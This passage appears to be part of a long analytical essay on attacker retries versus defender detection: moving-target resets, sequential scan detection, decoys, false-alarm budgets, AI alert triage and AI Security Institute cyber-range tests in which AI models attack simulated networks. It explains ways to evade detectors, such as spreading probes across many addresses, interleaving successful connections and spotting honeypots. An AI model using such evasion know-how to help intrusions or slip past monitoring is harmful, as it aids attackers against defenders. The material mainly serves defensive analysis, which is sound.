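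A reset sets n back to zero and returns the server to the defender. Over twenty probes with no reset, the attacker is almost certain to get in at least once. Resetting after every five probes lowers this chance only to 95%, after every two to 78%, and after every one to 63%. Resets can cancel what the attacker has learned, but the attacker still has its initial 4.9% chance on each of the twenty probes. Resets also help less against an attacker that needs only brief control, say to copy a file, than against one that needs to stay.

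Resets also have a downside for the defender. In Eghtesad and colleagues' simulations, each reset takes a server offline for seven time steps, so the defender has to choose carefully which servers to reset. But it can't see which ones the attacker controls. If a server has had few probes lately, it may be safe, or the attacker may have stopped probing because it already controls it.

Datar and Dujardin (2025), in *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence*, use the same formula and describe an attacker whose chances improve with each probe. However, their theorems are about an attacker that retries without learning, because their proofs give every probe the same chance of success, 1 − exp(−a), and they call the process memoryless. The formula fits this reading if it gives the chance that at least one of n + 1 equally promising probes works.

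They still show how costs can deter an attacker. In Datar and Dujardin's simulations, controlling the system earns one unit per time step. When a probe cost 0.05 units and resets cost little, the attacker did best by never starting. When a probe cost 0.01, the cost of a reset no longer affected the point at which the attacker would stop probing. Similarly, Jones, Outkin and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD*, proved that a defender in their model can make a rational attacker quit. A rational attacker quits because continuing isn't worth the cost, so I expect this kind of deterrence to be weak against software that can try again at almost no cost.

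Both models also allow at most one probe per time step, so they leave out an attacker with many copies.

### What failures tell the defender

Failed attempts are also evidence for the defender, if it can see them. In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) used failed connections to detect scanning, in which an attacker contacts many addresses on a network to find which ones answer. Most of a scanner's attempts fail because it is guessing, while people with a real reason to connect usually know which address they need.

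Suppose connections from harmless sources succeed 80% of the time and connections from scanners succeed 20% of the time. Scanners then fail 80% of the time and harmless sources 20%, so each failure multiplies the odds that a source is a scanner by four, and each success divides them by four. Jung and colleagues wanted to catch at least 99% of scanners and wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless sources, which gives a threshold of about 0.99/0.01 = 99. Consecutive failures multiply the odds by a total of 4, 16, 64 and then 256, so the fourth failure in a row passes the threshold.

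The multiplier applies to the odds before the failures. If those odds were 1 to 100, four failures raise them to about 2.6 to 1, so the failures are strong evidence but not proof.

On a day of traffic at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the test flagged all 122 scanners the laboratory's existing system had caught. It needed four addresses on average, while the existing system needed about 21. It also flagged hundreds of suspicious sources the existing system had missed, but Jung and colleagues admit that this argument is nearly circular, since they had picked those suspects by their high failure rates.

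The laboratory's experience suggests that acting on such evidence delays attackers. It reported that when its blocking failed, an attacker usually compromised a machine within hours, but with blocking it took days to weeks.

An attacker that knows how the test works can evade it by following each guess with a connection to a server it knows exists. A failed guess multiplies the odds by four, but the successful connection divides them by four again, so they never reach the threshold. The test is also slower on networks where machines and services come and go, because harmless connections fail more often there. If 40% of them failed, each failure would only double the odds, and the test would need seven in a row to pass 99. *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Alsaleh and van Oorschot, 2011) addresses this problem.

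### Spreading the probes over many identities

The test keeps a separate count for each internet address. An attacker that sends a hundred probes from one address will probably trigger the test within the first few. If it sends one probe from each of a hundred addresses, no count goes above 4. Even 34 addresses are enough, because each can send up to three probes, and three failures only bring a count to 64. Jung and colleagues left such distributed scans out of their study and thought the method would be difficult to adapt to them.

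Attackers were already spreading password guesses across many machines in 2008. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes a system that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from unique addresses, and never more than 20 in an hour. The machines worked through usernames in alphabetical order, starting at "aaa", with almost perfect coordination. *The Hail Mary Cloud And The Lessons Learned* (Hansteen, 2013) describes a similar network that kept breaking into Linux computers for several years, even after it attracted some media attention.

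If the defender can tell that the addresses belong together, it can add up their failures, and four are again enough. If it can't, it can still watch the site's total failures. Suppose a site gets 100 harmless connections an hour, of which about 20 fail. A hundred scanning probes in that hour add 80 failures, which is far outside normal variation. But if the site gets 10,000 harmless connections an hour, about 2,000 fail anyway, and that number commonly varies by about 40. The 100 probes cause only about 60 more failures than 100 harmless connections would, a difference that could easily be chance. Watching the total therefore works against attacks that are large compared with normal traffic, but a patient attacker can send fewer probes per hour by spreading them over time as well as across addresses.

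In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, Javed and Paxson (2013) applied this idea to eight years of logins at the same Berkeley laboratory. Their detector looked for periods when the site's overall failure rate had shifted, then identified the machines taking part from their past behaviour and how closely their targets matched. It flagged 99 periods, nine of them false alarms, and identified 9,306 attacking machines, two of which had broken in. It wrongly flagged 37 harmless machines. A detector that counted each machine's failures separately would have missed all of these attacks. Nobody knows how many attacks were too small to shift the site's failure rate.

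Defenders can also link attacking machines by the tools they share. In *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr reason that someone who spreads an attack over many machines will probably run the same software on all of them to save effort. Like the traces in the Lockheed Martin case, this clue gets weaker if AI makes new tools easy to make.

### Who learns faster

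Copies of an AI model can pool what they learn by writing it into shared notes, but copies that act at the same moment can't learn from one another's results. In the moving-target model with a at 0.05, if ten copies probe at once, each has the starting 4.9% chance of getting in, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 39%. If five go first and share their notes before the other five try, it is 83%. If they go one at a time, it is 94%. A single exchange of notes therefore gives the attacker most of the benefit of learning in two time steps instead of ten. The model favors the attacker by assuming that every failure teaches something new, when ten copies that make the same mistake may learn no more than one would.

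Defenders can also share what they learn, but some of it spreads much faster than the rest. In the 2009 campaign, Lockheed Martin's team used the first email's traces within a day, but fixing the underlying flaws took longer. Hutchins and colleagues record that Adobe patched the flaw used in the first two emails 19 days after documenting it. Microsoft patched the flaw used in the third email 50 days after the attempt. Until the patches came out, anyone without Lockheed Martin's list of traces was still exposed.

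Lists of traces are most useful when an attacker targets many places. About half of the large attacks that Javed and Paxson found at the laboratory were part of wider campaigns, and on average around 70% of the attacking machines also appeared at other sites in the same period. A shared list could have warned the next site, but it would have done little against attacks that targeted only the laboratory. Some traces also last longer than others. An attacker can change an address in minutes, but habits are harder to change. Hutchins and colleagues advise defenders to concentrate on whatever changes least from one intrusion to the next.

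An attacker can practise on a private copy of the defence without revealing anything to the defender. If the target uses a filter or firewall that anyone can buy or download, the attacker can install the same product on its own machines and fail as often as it likes. The thousands of tries in the spam experiment would then leave no trace at the target. Lowd and Meek's spammer takes more risk because it sends its messages to a test account behind the live filter, where the filter's owner could notice them.

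A private copy can reveal flaws in the product, but not the target's passwords, network layout or staff habits. It also goes out of date when the defender changes its settings or retrains its filter. To learn about those details and changes, the attacker has to probe the real system or observe the target. Private practice is therefore likely to help most with standard software and least with arrangements specific to one target.

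### Decoys

Defenders can also make exploration dangerous for an attacker by planting decoys. A decoy, such as a password that opens nothing or a server that does no work, has no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it is strong evidence of an intruder. Hutchins and colleagues include a decoy system, or *honeypot*, in their grid of defences, for use against an intruder who has reached the final stage.

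Suppose an intruder is looking for one machine on a network with ten decoys, and can't tell decoys from real machines. If touching a decoy ends the campaign, the intruder succeeds only if it reaches its target before any decoy. The chance of that is 1/11, or about 9%, however many ordinary machines there are. Retries don't help, because the intruder can't try again after touching a decoy.

The usual objection to decoys is that a capable attacker will learn to spot them. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to IP Address* models two ways this could happen. A decoy with little computing power may respond more slowly than a real machine, and a decoy that imitates only part of a protocol may answer an unusual request incorrectly. If the attacker could recognise each decoy 90% of the time and never mistook its target for a decoy, its chance of success would rise from 9% to about 62%.

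However, both of these checks involve contacting the machine, which may itself raise the alarm. False passwords are even harder to check, because the surest way to test one is to use it. An attacker may be able to avoid raising the alarm by studying a commercial decoy product in private, or by noticing that a password looks too easy to find. It could also sacrifice one instance to test each suspected decoy and pass the result to the others, unless catching one instance lets the defender shut them all down.

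A defender can make such knowledge out of date by moving its defenses. In *A Receding-Horizon MDP Approach for Performance Evaluation of Moving Target Defense* (Qian, Fu and Zhu, 2020), the attacker has to scout repeatedly for the network's intrusion detectors and plan a new route each time. Moving decoys could have the same effect, but an attacker that has learned what a decoy looks like can still use that knowledge after the move.

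### Who gains from a failure

Valizadeh and van Dijk describe a game in which both sides learn at the same time. The attacker searches for hidden machines while the defender collects evidence of the search. The game ends when the attacker has found enough machines or the defender has enough evidence to move them.

Suppose the defender sees every failed probe and resets the server after the fourth, because four straight failures would pass Jung and colleagues' threshold. The table uses the moving-target formula, with a = 0.05, to show the attacker's chance of getting in before that reset and how it changes with the circumstances.

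| Circumstances | Attacker's chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| The defender resets after four failures | 39% |
| The reset comes only after ten failures, because the defender is slow to act or to link the probes | 94% |
| The attacker first learns as much as ten probes would teach it on a private copy, then makes four live probes | 92% |
| The attacker practises in the same way, but the defence changes before the live probes and the practice is useless | 39% |
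| The defender resets after every failure, and the attacker makes four probes | 18% |

A failure therefore helps the attacker when only the attacker sees it, or when the defender sees it but the next try comes before the defender responds. It helps the defender when the defender can connect it to other failures and make a relevant change before the next try. If the defender only resets the server, the attacker can return for another four probes at the same odds, and after five such rounds it has a 92% chance of having got in at least once. To do better, the defender must use what the failures revealed to close the flaw or remove the attacker.

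## How false alarms limit what defenders can act on

A defender who resets a server after four failed probes has to know that the probes came from an attacker. Usually the defender has only an alarm, and most alarms from intrusion detectors are false, partly because detectors make mistakes but mainly because attacks are rare.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates the problem with a medical test. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

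The same arithmetic applies to intrusions. The *base rate*, b, is the share of all monitored events that really belong to an attack. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of harmless events that a detector flags. If the detector flags a fraction D of the attack events, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

Axelsson's example is a small office whose computers log about a million records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day leave about ten records each, so about 20 of the million records come from intrusions, and b is 1 in 50,000. For two in three alarms to be real, even a detector that flags all 20 can flag only about ten harmless records, which is a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000. If it flags only 70% of the intrusion records at that rate, 58% of its alarms are real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, a detector that flags all 20 also flags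 about 1,000 harmless records, so only 2% of its alarms are real.

These figures are correct, except that the 1999 version misprints two thirds as "0.66%". The inputs are less certain, and Axelsson calls the probabilities subjective in the longer 2000 version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The requirement would be easier to meet if there were more intrusions. With twenty a day instead of two, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would be enough.

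Axelsson also had to guess how many false alarms people would tolerate. Nobody had yet tested this on security staff, but research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would stop trusting a detector if half its alarms were false. Several of the detectors Axelsson compared with this standard had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. The best came close to meeting it, but in the largest test the detectors caught far fewer attacks of kinds that were new to them.

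### The false-alarm budget

Even analysts who never lost faith would run out of time. A *false-alarm budget* is the number of false alarms a defender can afford to investigate in a given time. If a team can investigate 200 alarms a day on a network with ten million events a day, and nearly all of those events are harmless, the highest false-alarm rate it can afford is

200 / 10,000,000 = 1 in 50,000

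If traffic grows tenfold and the team stays the same size, the limit falls to 1 in 500,000. Harmless AI agents could cause this growth, since they log in, call other services and retry at machine speed. They could also make each event harder to judge, because repeated failures and activity at three in the morning would no longer be unusual.

Axelsson expected faster computers to produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions, which would lower the base rate. AI attackers might prevent that by attacking more often. If records and attacks both grew tenfold, the share of alarms that are real would stay the same at any given false-alarm rate, but defenders would have ten times as many alarms to check.

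Some real security teams already receive far more alerts than they can check. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, analysed 115 million alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its *security operations centre*, the team that monitors its network for attacks, received them between 2018 and 2022. The network monitor raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% of all the alerts were related to a successful attack. If all nine members of the team did nothing but check alerts for eight hours a day, they would have about eleven seconds for each one on the quietest days and two seconds on the busiest. In 2020 the team began to handle some of the alerts automatically, for example by blocking the internet addresses involved.

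### What a stricter threshold gives up

Most detectors give each event a score and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold cuts false alarms but lets more attacks through, and how many more depends on how much the scores of attacks and harmless events overlap. Suppose, for example, that both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the average attack scores three standard deviations above the average harmless event.

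| False-alarm rate | Share of attack events the detector catches |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 46% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 13% |
| 1 in 500,000 | 5% |

The detector is the same in every row. It could catch nearly half of attack events, but a team with a false-alarm limit of 1 in 50,000 has to settle for 13%, and growth in harmless traffic alone can reduce that to 5%. So when an intruder leaves traces at some stage, the defender has a chance to detect it, but often can't act on that chance without too many false alarms.

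Tests of real detectors show a similar trade-off. *CT0* (2026) compares an AI system for security tasks with a simple check of where an email comes from and where its links lead. On 1,000 emails, the AI system caught 92.6% of phishing attempts and wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless messages. The simple check caught 83.8% and wrongly flagged 0.2%. If a company received 10,000 emails a day, 100 of them phishing, the AI system would catch about nine more phishing emails each day than the simple check but raise about 650 more false alarms.

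Detectors that use fixed rules instead of scores have the same problem. A rule that matches a general feature of an attack should catch more variants than one that matches an exact trace. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of rules at security operations centres, found that general rules also caused significantly more unnecessary work.

### Seven detectors and one team

A defender might build a detector for each stage of an attack. But one team handles the alarms from all of them, so the false alarms add up. Suppose a network handles ten million user sessions a day, and seven detectors each check every session. If each detector falsely flags 1 in 50,000 sessions, the team gets 1,400 false alarms a day. To keep the total at 200, each detector has to falsely flag only 1 in 350,000. With the same bell curves as before, each then catches about 6% of the intrusions that pass through its stage.

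The chance that at least one of the seven goes off during an intrusion is then 36%, compared with 64% if the team could handle all 1,400 false alarms. The effect is larger if the attacker can retry. Under the retry formula s/(s + d), an attacker that succeeds on half its tries and has a 6% chance of being detected on each has a 44% chance of passing all seven stages. With ten times the traffic, the detection rate the team can handle falls to about 2%, and the attacker's chance rises to 73%.

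The team can do much better with the same detectors if it loosens each one to flag 1 in 1,000 harmless sessions and investigates only sessions that set off at least two. If false alarms are independent, about one harmless session in 48,000 does this, which makes 209 false alarms a day. That is nearly the same workload as before, but 91% of the intrusions that go through all seven stages now set off at least two detectors.

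| What the team investigates (about 200 false alarms a day) | Share of seven-stage intrusions it notices, ten million sessions a day | The same, with 100 million sessions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every alarm from seven strict detectors | 36% | 15% |
| Only sessions that set off two of seven looser detectors | 91% | 74% |

The best argument for the kill chain as a defensive idea is that an attack with many stages gives the defender more signals to combine. Because harmless events far outnumber attacks, a single weak signal is little evidence of an attack, but two in the same session are rarely a coincidence.

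However, the calculation makes two assumptions that favor the defender. First, it assumes that false alarms are independent, but one harmless cause can set off several detectors at once. If one session in 1,000 belongs to an administrator whose ordinary work looks like several stages of an attack, the team gets another 10,000 alerts a day. Second, it assumes that the defender can connect the stages. An intruder that uses a different account or machine for each stage leaves traces in seven sessions, and the defender has to work out that they are related.

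Some results from real networks are encouraging. Roelofs et al. (2024) combined weak signals from the alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees. Their system found all 592 known attacks, with only two false positives. That total can't include attacks that nobody at the company had noticed.

### Waiting for a second signal

Defenders who combine signals usually have to wait for them. In the example, the second alarm comes at about the fourth stage on average, and by then the intruder may have installed its backdoor. Responding to the first alarm would stop some intrusions earlier, but with the detectors at that setting, defenders would have to respond to about 70,000 false alarms a day.

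*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* models how long a defender should wait before acting, weighing the cost of acting on a false alarm against the cost of leaving a real intruder alone. The best waiting time is hard to apply in practice, so the paper also derives a simpler, short-sighted rule. In simulations, this rule did better than *m-strike* policies, which act after a fixed number of signals. The sequential test that Jung and colleagues used to detect scanning is related, because it acts only when the accumulated evidence is strong enough.

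Waiting for more evidence works better against a slow attacker than a fast one. If an intruder takes days between stages, waiting a few hours does little harm. But an AI attacker might complete several stages before a person has read the first alert. Software can combine the signals just as quickly, but someone has to decide whether it may also act on them.

### Which way retries push

An attacker that tries again gives the defender another chance to catch it, but also lengthens the queue of alerts. At the Illinois centre, at least 27% of the alerts came from failed attacks. Another 49% were *benign triggers*, in which legitimate activity correctly matched a detection rule. Yang and colleagues argue that both kinds cause problems for software that learns from past alerts, because a failed attack can look much like a successful one.

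Suppose a team can investigate 200 alerts a day and already gets 200 false alarms a day. An attacker's failed attempts then set off 1,800 more alerts in one day. If the team picks 200 of the 2,000 at random, it has only a 10% chance of checking any particular one, so it will probably miss an alert about the one attempt that got in. But about 180 of the 200 alerts it checks will come from the attacker.

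Whether this helps the attacker depends on what the team finds. If investigating any one of those 180 alerts exposes the whole campaign, triggering so many was a serious mistake. But if each alert leads only to a rented address that the team blocks before closing the case, the attacker has used up 90% of the team's day and lost little.

Defenders can shorten the queue by grouping repeated alerts or by ignoring attempts that failed. *Ruling the Unruly* found that rules without these features caused significantly more work. But ignoring failures discards evidence that could reveal a campaign before it succeeds. Grouping keeps more of this evidence if the defender can tell which alerts belong together.

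Most of the alerts from one break-in at the Illinois centre came too late to prevent it. In November 2021 an attacker tried several machines without success, then got in through a badly configured database at 03:42 the next morning. Two minutes later the attacker was downloading files. Yang and colleagues traced about 1,100 alerts to the attack. Only one concerned the attacker's own address, while 1,069 came from the captured server's later attempts to log in to other machines.

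More staff would not have solved everything, since four of the eleven successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 raised no network alert. Even with so many alerts, the centre detected 66% of its 227 known successful attacks since 2002 on the day they happened.

### What people do when most alarms are false

*Alert fatigue* is the decline in attention and response when most alarms prove false. The often-repeated figure of 99% comes from the title of a study by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), *99% False Positives*, but it is one analyst's estimate. They surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven operations centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. They also found that most of what analysts called false positives were benign triggers. In one example, a shop's website sold a type of folding table called a drop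 table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack.

A more accurate detector would not remove these alarms. The rule had matched what it was meant to match, and only someone who knew the shop's business could tell that the match was harmless. Alahmadi and colleagues also describe analysts who pass doubtful alarms on to their customers to be safe, which leaves the customers to check them.

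Evidence that fatigue makes people miss attacks is harder to find. The best-known case is the theft of card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a new detection tool spotted the malicious software, and the company's operations centre in Bangalore passed the alarm to its centre in Minneapolis, which ignored it. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, defenders also raised alarms without acting on them. Neither case shows how often fatigue is the reason defenders fail to act, or how many similar alarms had been false.

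People who look at an alarm often judge it correctly. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, showed twelve members of an operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The participants made the right decision 83% of the time, though they could rarely justify it correctly. But they knew someone was watching, so the result provides little evidence about the alarms they would skip on a busy day.

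A controlled experiment found that false alarms did less harm than alert fatigue would suggest. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 volunteers at an American university each judged 50 alarms about logins from places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in the time available. Half the alarms were false for one group and 86% for the other. The second group took 40% longer, and its median precision (the share of alarms passed on that were real) was 33%, compared with 80% for the first group. But the share of real attacks caught did not differ significantly between the groups, with medians of 83% and 86%.

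Even the fall in precision mostly reflects the mix of alarms. The first group wrongly passed on about a fifth of the false alarms. If the second group had done so at the same rate, its precision would have been about 40%, because it saw 43 false alarms and only seven real ones. Both groups judged about three quarters of alarms correctly. But the task took less than an hour, and even the second group's 14% share of real alarms is very high compared with real operations centres.

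Studies of visual search tested much rarer targets. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. They also decided more quickly that nothing was there when tools were rare.

Later studies disagreed about the cause. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many of these misses were hasty responses that people corrected when the experiment let them. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, and that most attempts to reduce the effect have had limited success. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association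 for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%.

Reading alerts differs from searching pictures, and an analyst can look up more information before deciding. But only 0.01% of the alerts at the Illinois centre were connected with successful attacks, far below the 0.15% that marked the rarest items in the game. A one-hour test with seven real attacks among 50 alarms can't rule out a similar effect when real attacks are that rare.

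### How AI triage changes the budget

*Triage* is the first check of an alert, when someone closes it or passes it on for a fuller investigation. AI models can now read an alert, search the logs around it and make that decision. They don't get tired and cost far less per alert than a person, so they might seem to remove the limit on how many alerts a defender can check.

In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built by their employer, Amazon Web Services, so the results are the vendor's own. The agent caught 97.1% of 475 simulated attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of 319 harmless alerts. They estimate that human analysts catch roughly 85–90% of attacks and correctly dismiss roughly 70–80% of harmless alerts, based on operational data rather than the same test.

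*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google and two American universities, reports much worse results from common ways of using a model. The researchers tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on 1,247 alerts from a recording of a four-day attack. Of these alerts, 225 belonged to the attack. Five methods missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The best method was the simplest, which made a few searches and then decided.

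One recurring error was to treat an empty search as a sign that there was no attack. When one method's searches returned no records, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. Asking the model to review its own decision led to more errors. In one method, the review corrected 16 mistakes but introduced 79 new ones.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides whether the evidence is good enough. Closing an alert requires stronger evidence than passing it on. With the same model, this system missed only 3.1% of attack alerts and wrongly passed on about a dozen harmless ones.

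That is a large improvement, but the test was easier than it sounds. Two rules about web-server errors raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Someone who escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Harmless activity often sets off such rules in a real network, so the result may not carry over.

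*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports higher accuracy for a newer model, GPT-5, which judged 98 of 100 alerts correctly. On a second set of 35, it caught four of the five attacks. It raised no false alarms on the 80 harmless alerts across both sets, but a model that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless alerts would still have a 5% chance of doing as well. Eighty alerts are far too few to show whether a system meets a false-alarm limit such as 1 in 50,000.

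The next table applies these error rates to 24,000 harmless alerts a day, the number the Illinois centre receives on its quietest days. The comparison is rough because the three studies used different alerts.

| Test | Attacks missed | Harmless alerts passed on | False alarms left per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's agent, vendor figures (Begimher and colleagues) | 2.9% | 26.6% | About 6,400 |
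| GPT-4.1, simplest method (Tsegai and colleagues) | 40.4% | About 0.1% | About 20 |
| GPT-4.1, three-way check (Tsegai and colleagues) | 3.1% | About 1.2% | About 280 |
| GPT-5, both sets (*Before You Hand Over the Wheel*) | 3 of 55 | None of 80 | Anywhere from none to about 900 |

AI triage can therefore save a great deal of work without removing the limit on how many alerts a team can investigate. A system that cuts 24,000 alerts to 280 still leaves too many for a team that can investigate 200 a day. Stronger models will probably reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, but those gains would have to outpace growth in traffic, and an attacker can use similar models to find out what the defender's models dismiss.

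### New errors from relying on AI

A person who checks the AI's decisions adds less protection than one might expect. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product for Microsoft, so it too is a vendor study. In it, 167 professional analysts judged emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Some saw the agent's verdicts, some worked through a queue that the agent had sorted without their knowledge, and a control group had no help. With the agent, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono reached this figure by assuming that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts never look at emails it has cleared. With more pessimistic assumptions about the agent's accuracy and the share of malicious emails, the figure fell to 3.1.

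The agent had judged all the emails in the study correctly, so Bono planted some wrong verdicts to see how analysts would react. When the agent had wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group. When it had wrongly flagged a harmless email, their error rate was not significantly different from the control group's.

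This is a common-cause failure involving a person and a machine. If the agent wrongly clears 20% of malicious emails, about 9% of all malicious emails get past both the agent and an analyst who sees its verdict. If analysts stayed as alert as the control group, only about 3% would. Bono concludes that analysts should not spend time on cleared emails. That saves a lot of work, but it lets the full 20% through. The control group also missed about a fifth of malicious emails, so an organisation might reasonably accept that miss rate in return for less work.

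*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in aviation and medical diagnosis, and notes that the bias varies in strength with the task, the design of the software and whether people are accountable for the result.

Practitioners seem aware of the risk. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security operations workers at 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. The interviewees said their worries had shifted from false alarms to missing attacks because they relied too much on the models. Most liked the idea of using models for repetitive work such as reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks. Many still felt that competition left them little choice but to adopt the technology.

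### When software acts on the alarm

Faster triage helps little if the alert then waits for a person to approve a response. Letting software disconnect a machine or suspend an account without approval could cut the response time from hours to seconds, but false alarms would then interrupt people's work as well as use up analysts' time. With ten million events a day and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 50,000, an automatic system would wrongly disconnect a machine or suspend an account 200 times a day.

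Target's tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but the security staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common, because most operations centres distrust their tools and want to avoid any automatic decision that could disrupt the business. Even a correct detection may therefore fail to stop an attack if staff don't trust the tool enough to let it act.

A defender can accept more mistakes when each one does little harm. Blocking an outside address, as the Illinois centre does, disrupts little and is easy to undo, so software can do it on fairly weak evidence. Shutting down a payment system or a hospital's records may do more harm than many intrusions would, so it requires much stronger evidence. This gives an attacker an advantage in the later stages, when it may have reached systems that the defender is reluctant to turn off. If the defender allows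 automatic shutdowns, an attacker that learns what triggers them can take those systems offline without breaking into them.

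## Controlled tests that give AI attackers more tries

Researchers can measure some of the quantities that the earlier calculations assumed by using a *cyber range*, a simulated network for testing attacks that take many steps. They have a model attack the same network several times without human help and record how far it gets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, has published a long series of such results.

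### Two networks with nobody defending them

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes AISI's first two ranges. The Last Ones imitates a company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system that takes seven. The attacker starts with access to the network in both, so neither range tests how it gets in.

AISI ran seven models with budgets of 10 million and 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The budget limits how much a model can try in one run. If a step fails, the model keeps its earlier progress and can try the step another way, with nobody there to catch it. A single run is therefore a long series of attempts at individual stages.

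With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A tenfold larger budget increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%, and AISI found no point at which more tokens stopped helping. The best run completed 22 steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about six hours for that much progress and 14 hours for the whole attack. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third step.

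The gains were *log-linear*, meaning that each tenfold increase in the token budget adds roughly the same number of steps. Ten times the tokens took Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to about 16, a gain of about six. If that trend continued, an average run would need several hundred times the larger budget to reach step 32. This is a rough extrapolation, and the budget needed would probably be even larger if the later steps are harder. More tries within a run do help, but each additional step takes a rapidly growing number of tokens.

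In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete captures of the company network. Anthropic's Mythos Preview captured it in three of ten runs and completed an average of 22 steps, about what the trend line predicts for Opus 4.6 with ten times as many tokens. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model captured the company network in six of ten runs and the industrial one in three of ten. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten runs, while the best two of the four closed models that had solved it by then did so in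 six and seven of ten.

| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones (32 steps) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower (7 steps) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| July | The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
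| December | Zero Energy (hardened, no planted route) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

### From one run to five

Each run is one attempt at the whole chain. If a run succeeds three times in ten, and the attacker makes five independent runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Ten runs are a small sample, though. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. Across that range, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds would be between 29% and more than 99%.

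Treating the runs as independent is fairly reasonable here. When the same model attacks an unchanged network from the start each time, the runs differ mainly because the model makes different choices by chance. The 83% is therefore a fair estimate for five more runs on The Last Ones. It is a much worse estimate for five runs on another network, because the difficulty seems to lie in a few particular steps.

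AISI's averages are weak evidence of this. If ten runs averaged 22 steps and three of them completed all 32, the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18. If every step had been equally hard, failed runs would have stopped after about 12 on average. Mythos Preview evidently completed the early steps fairly reliably and failed at harder ones later.

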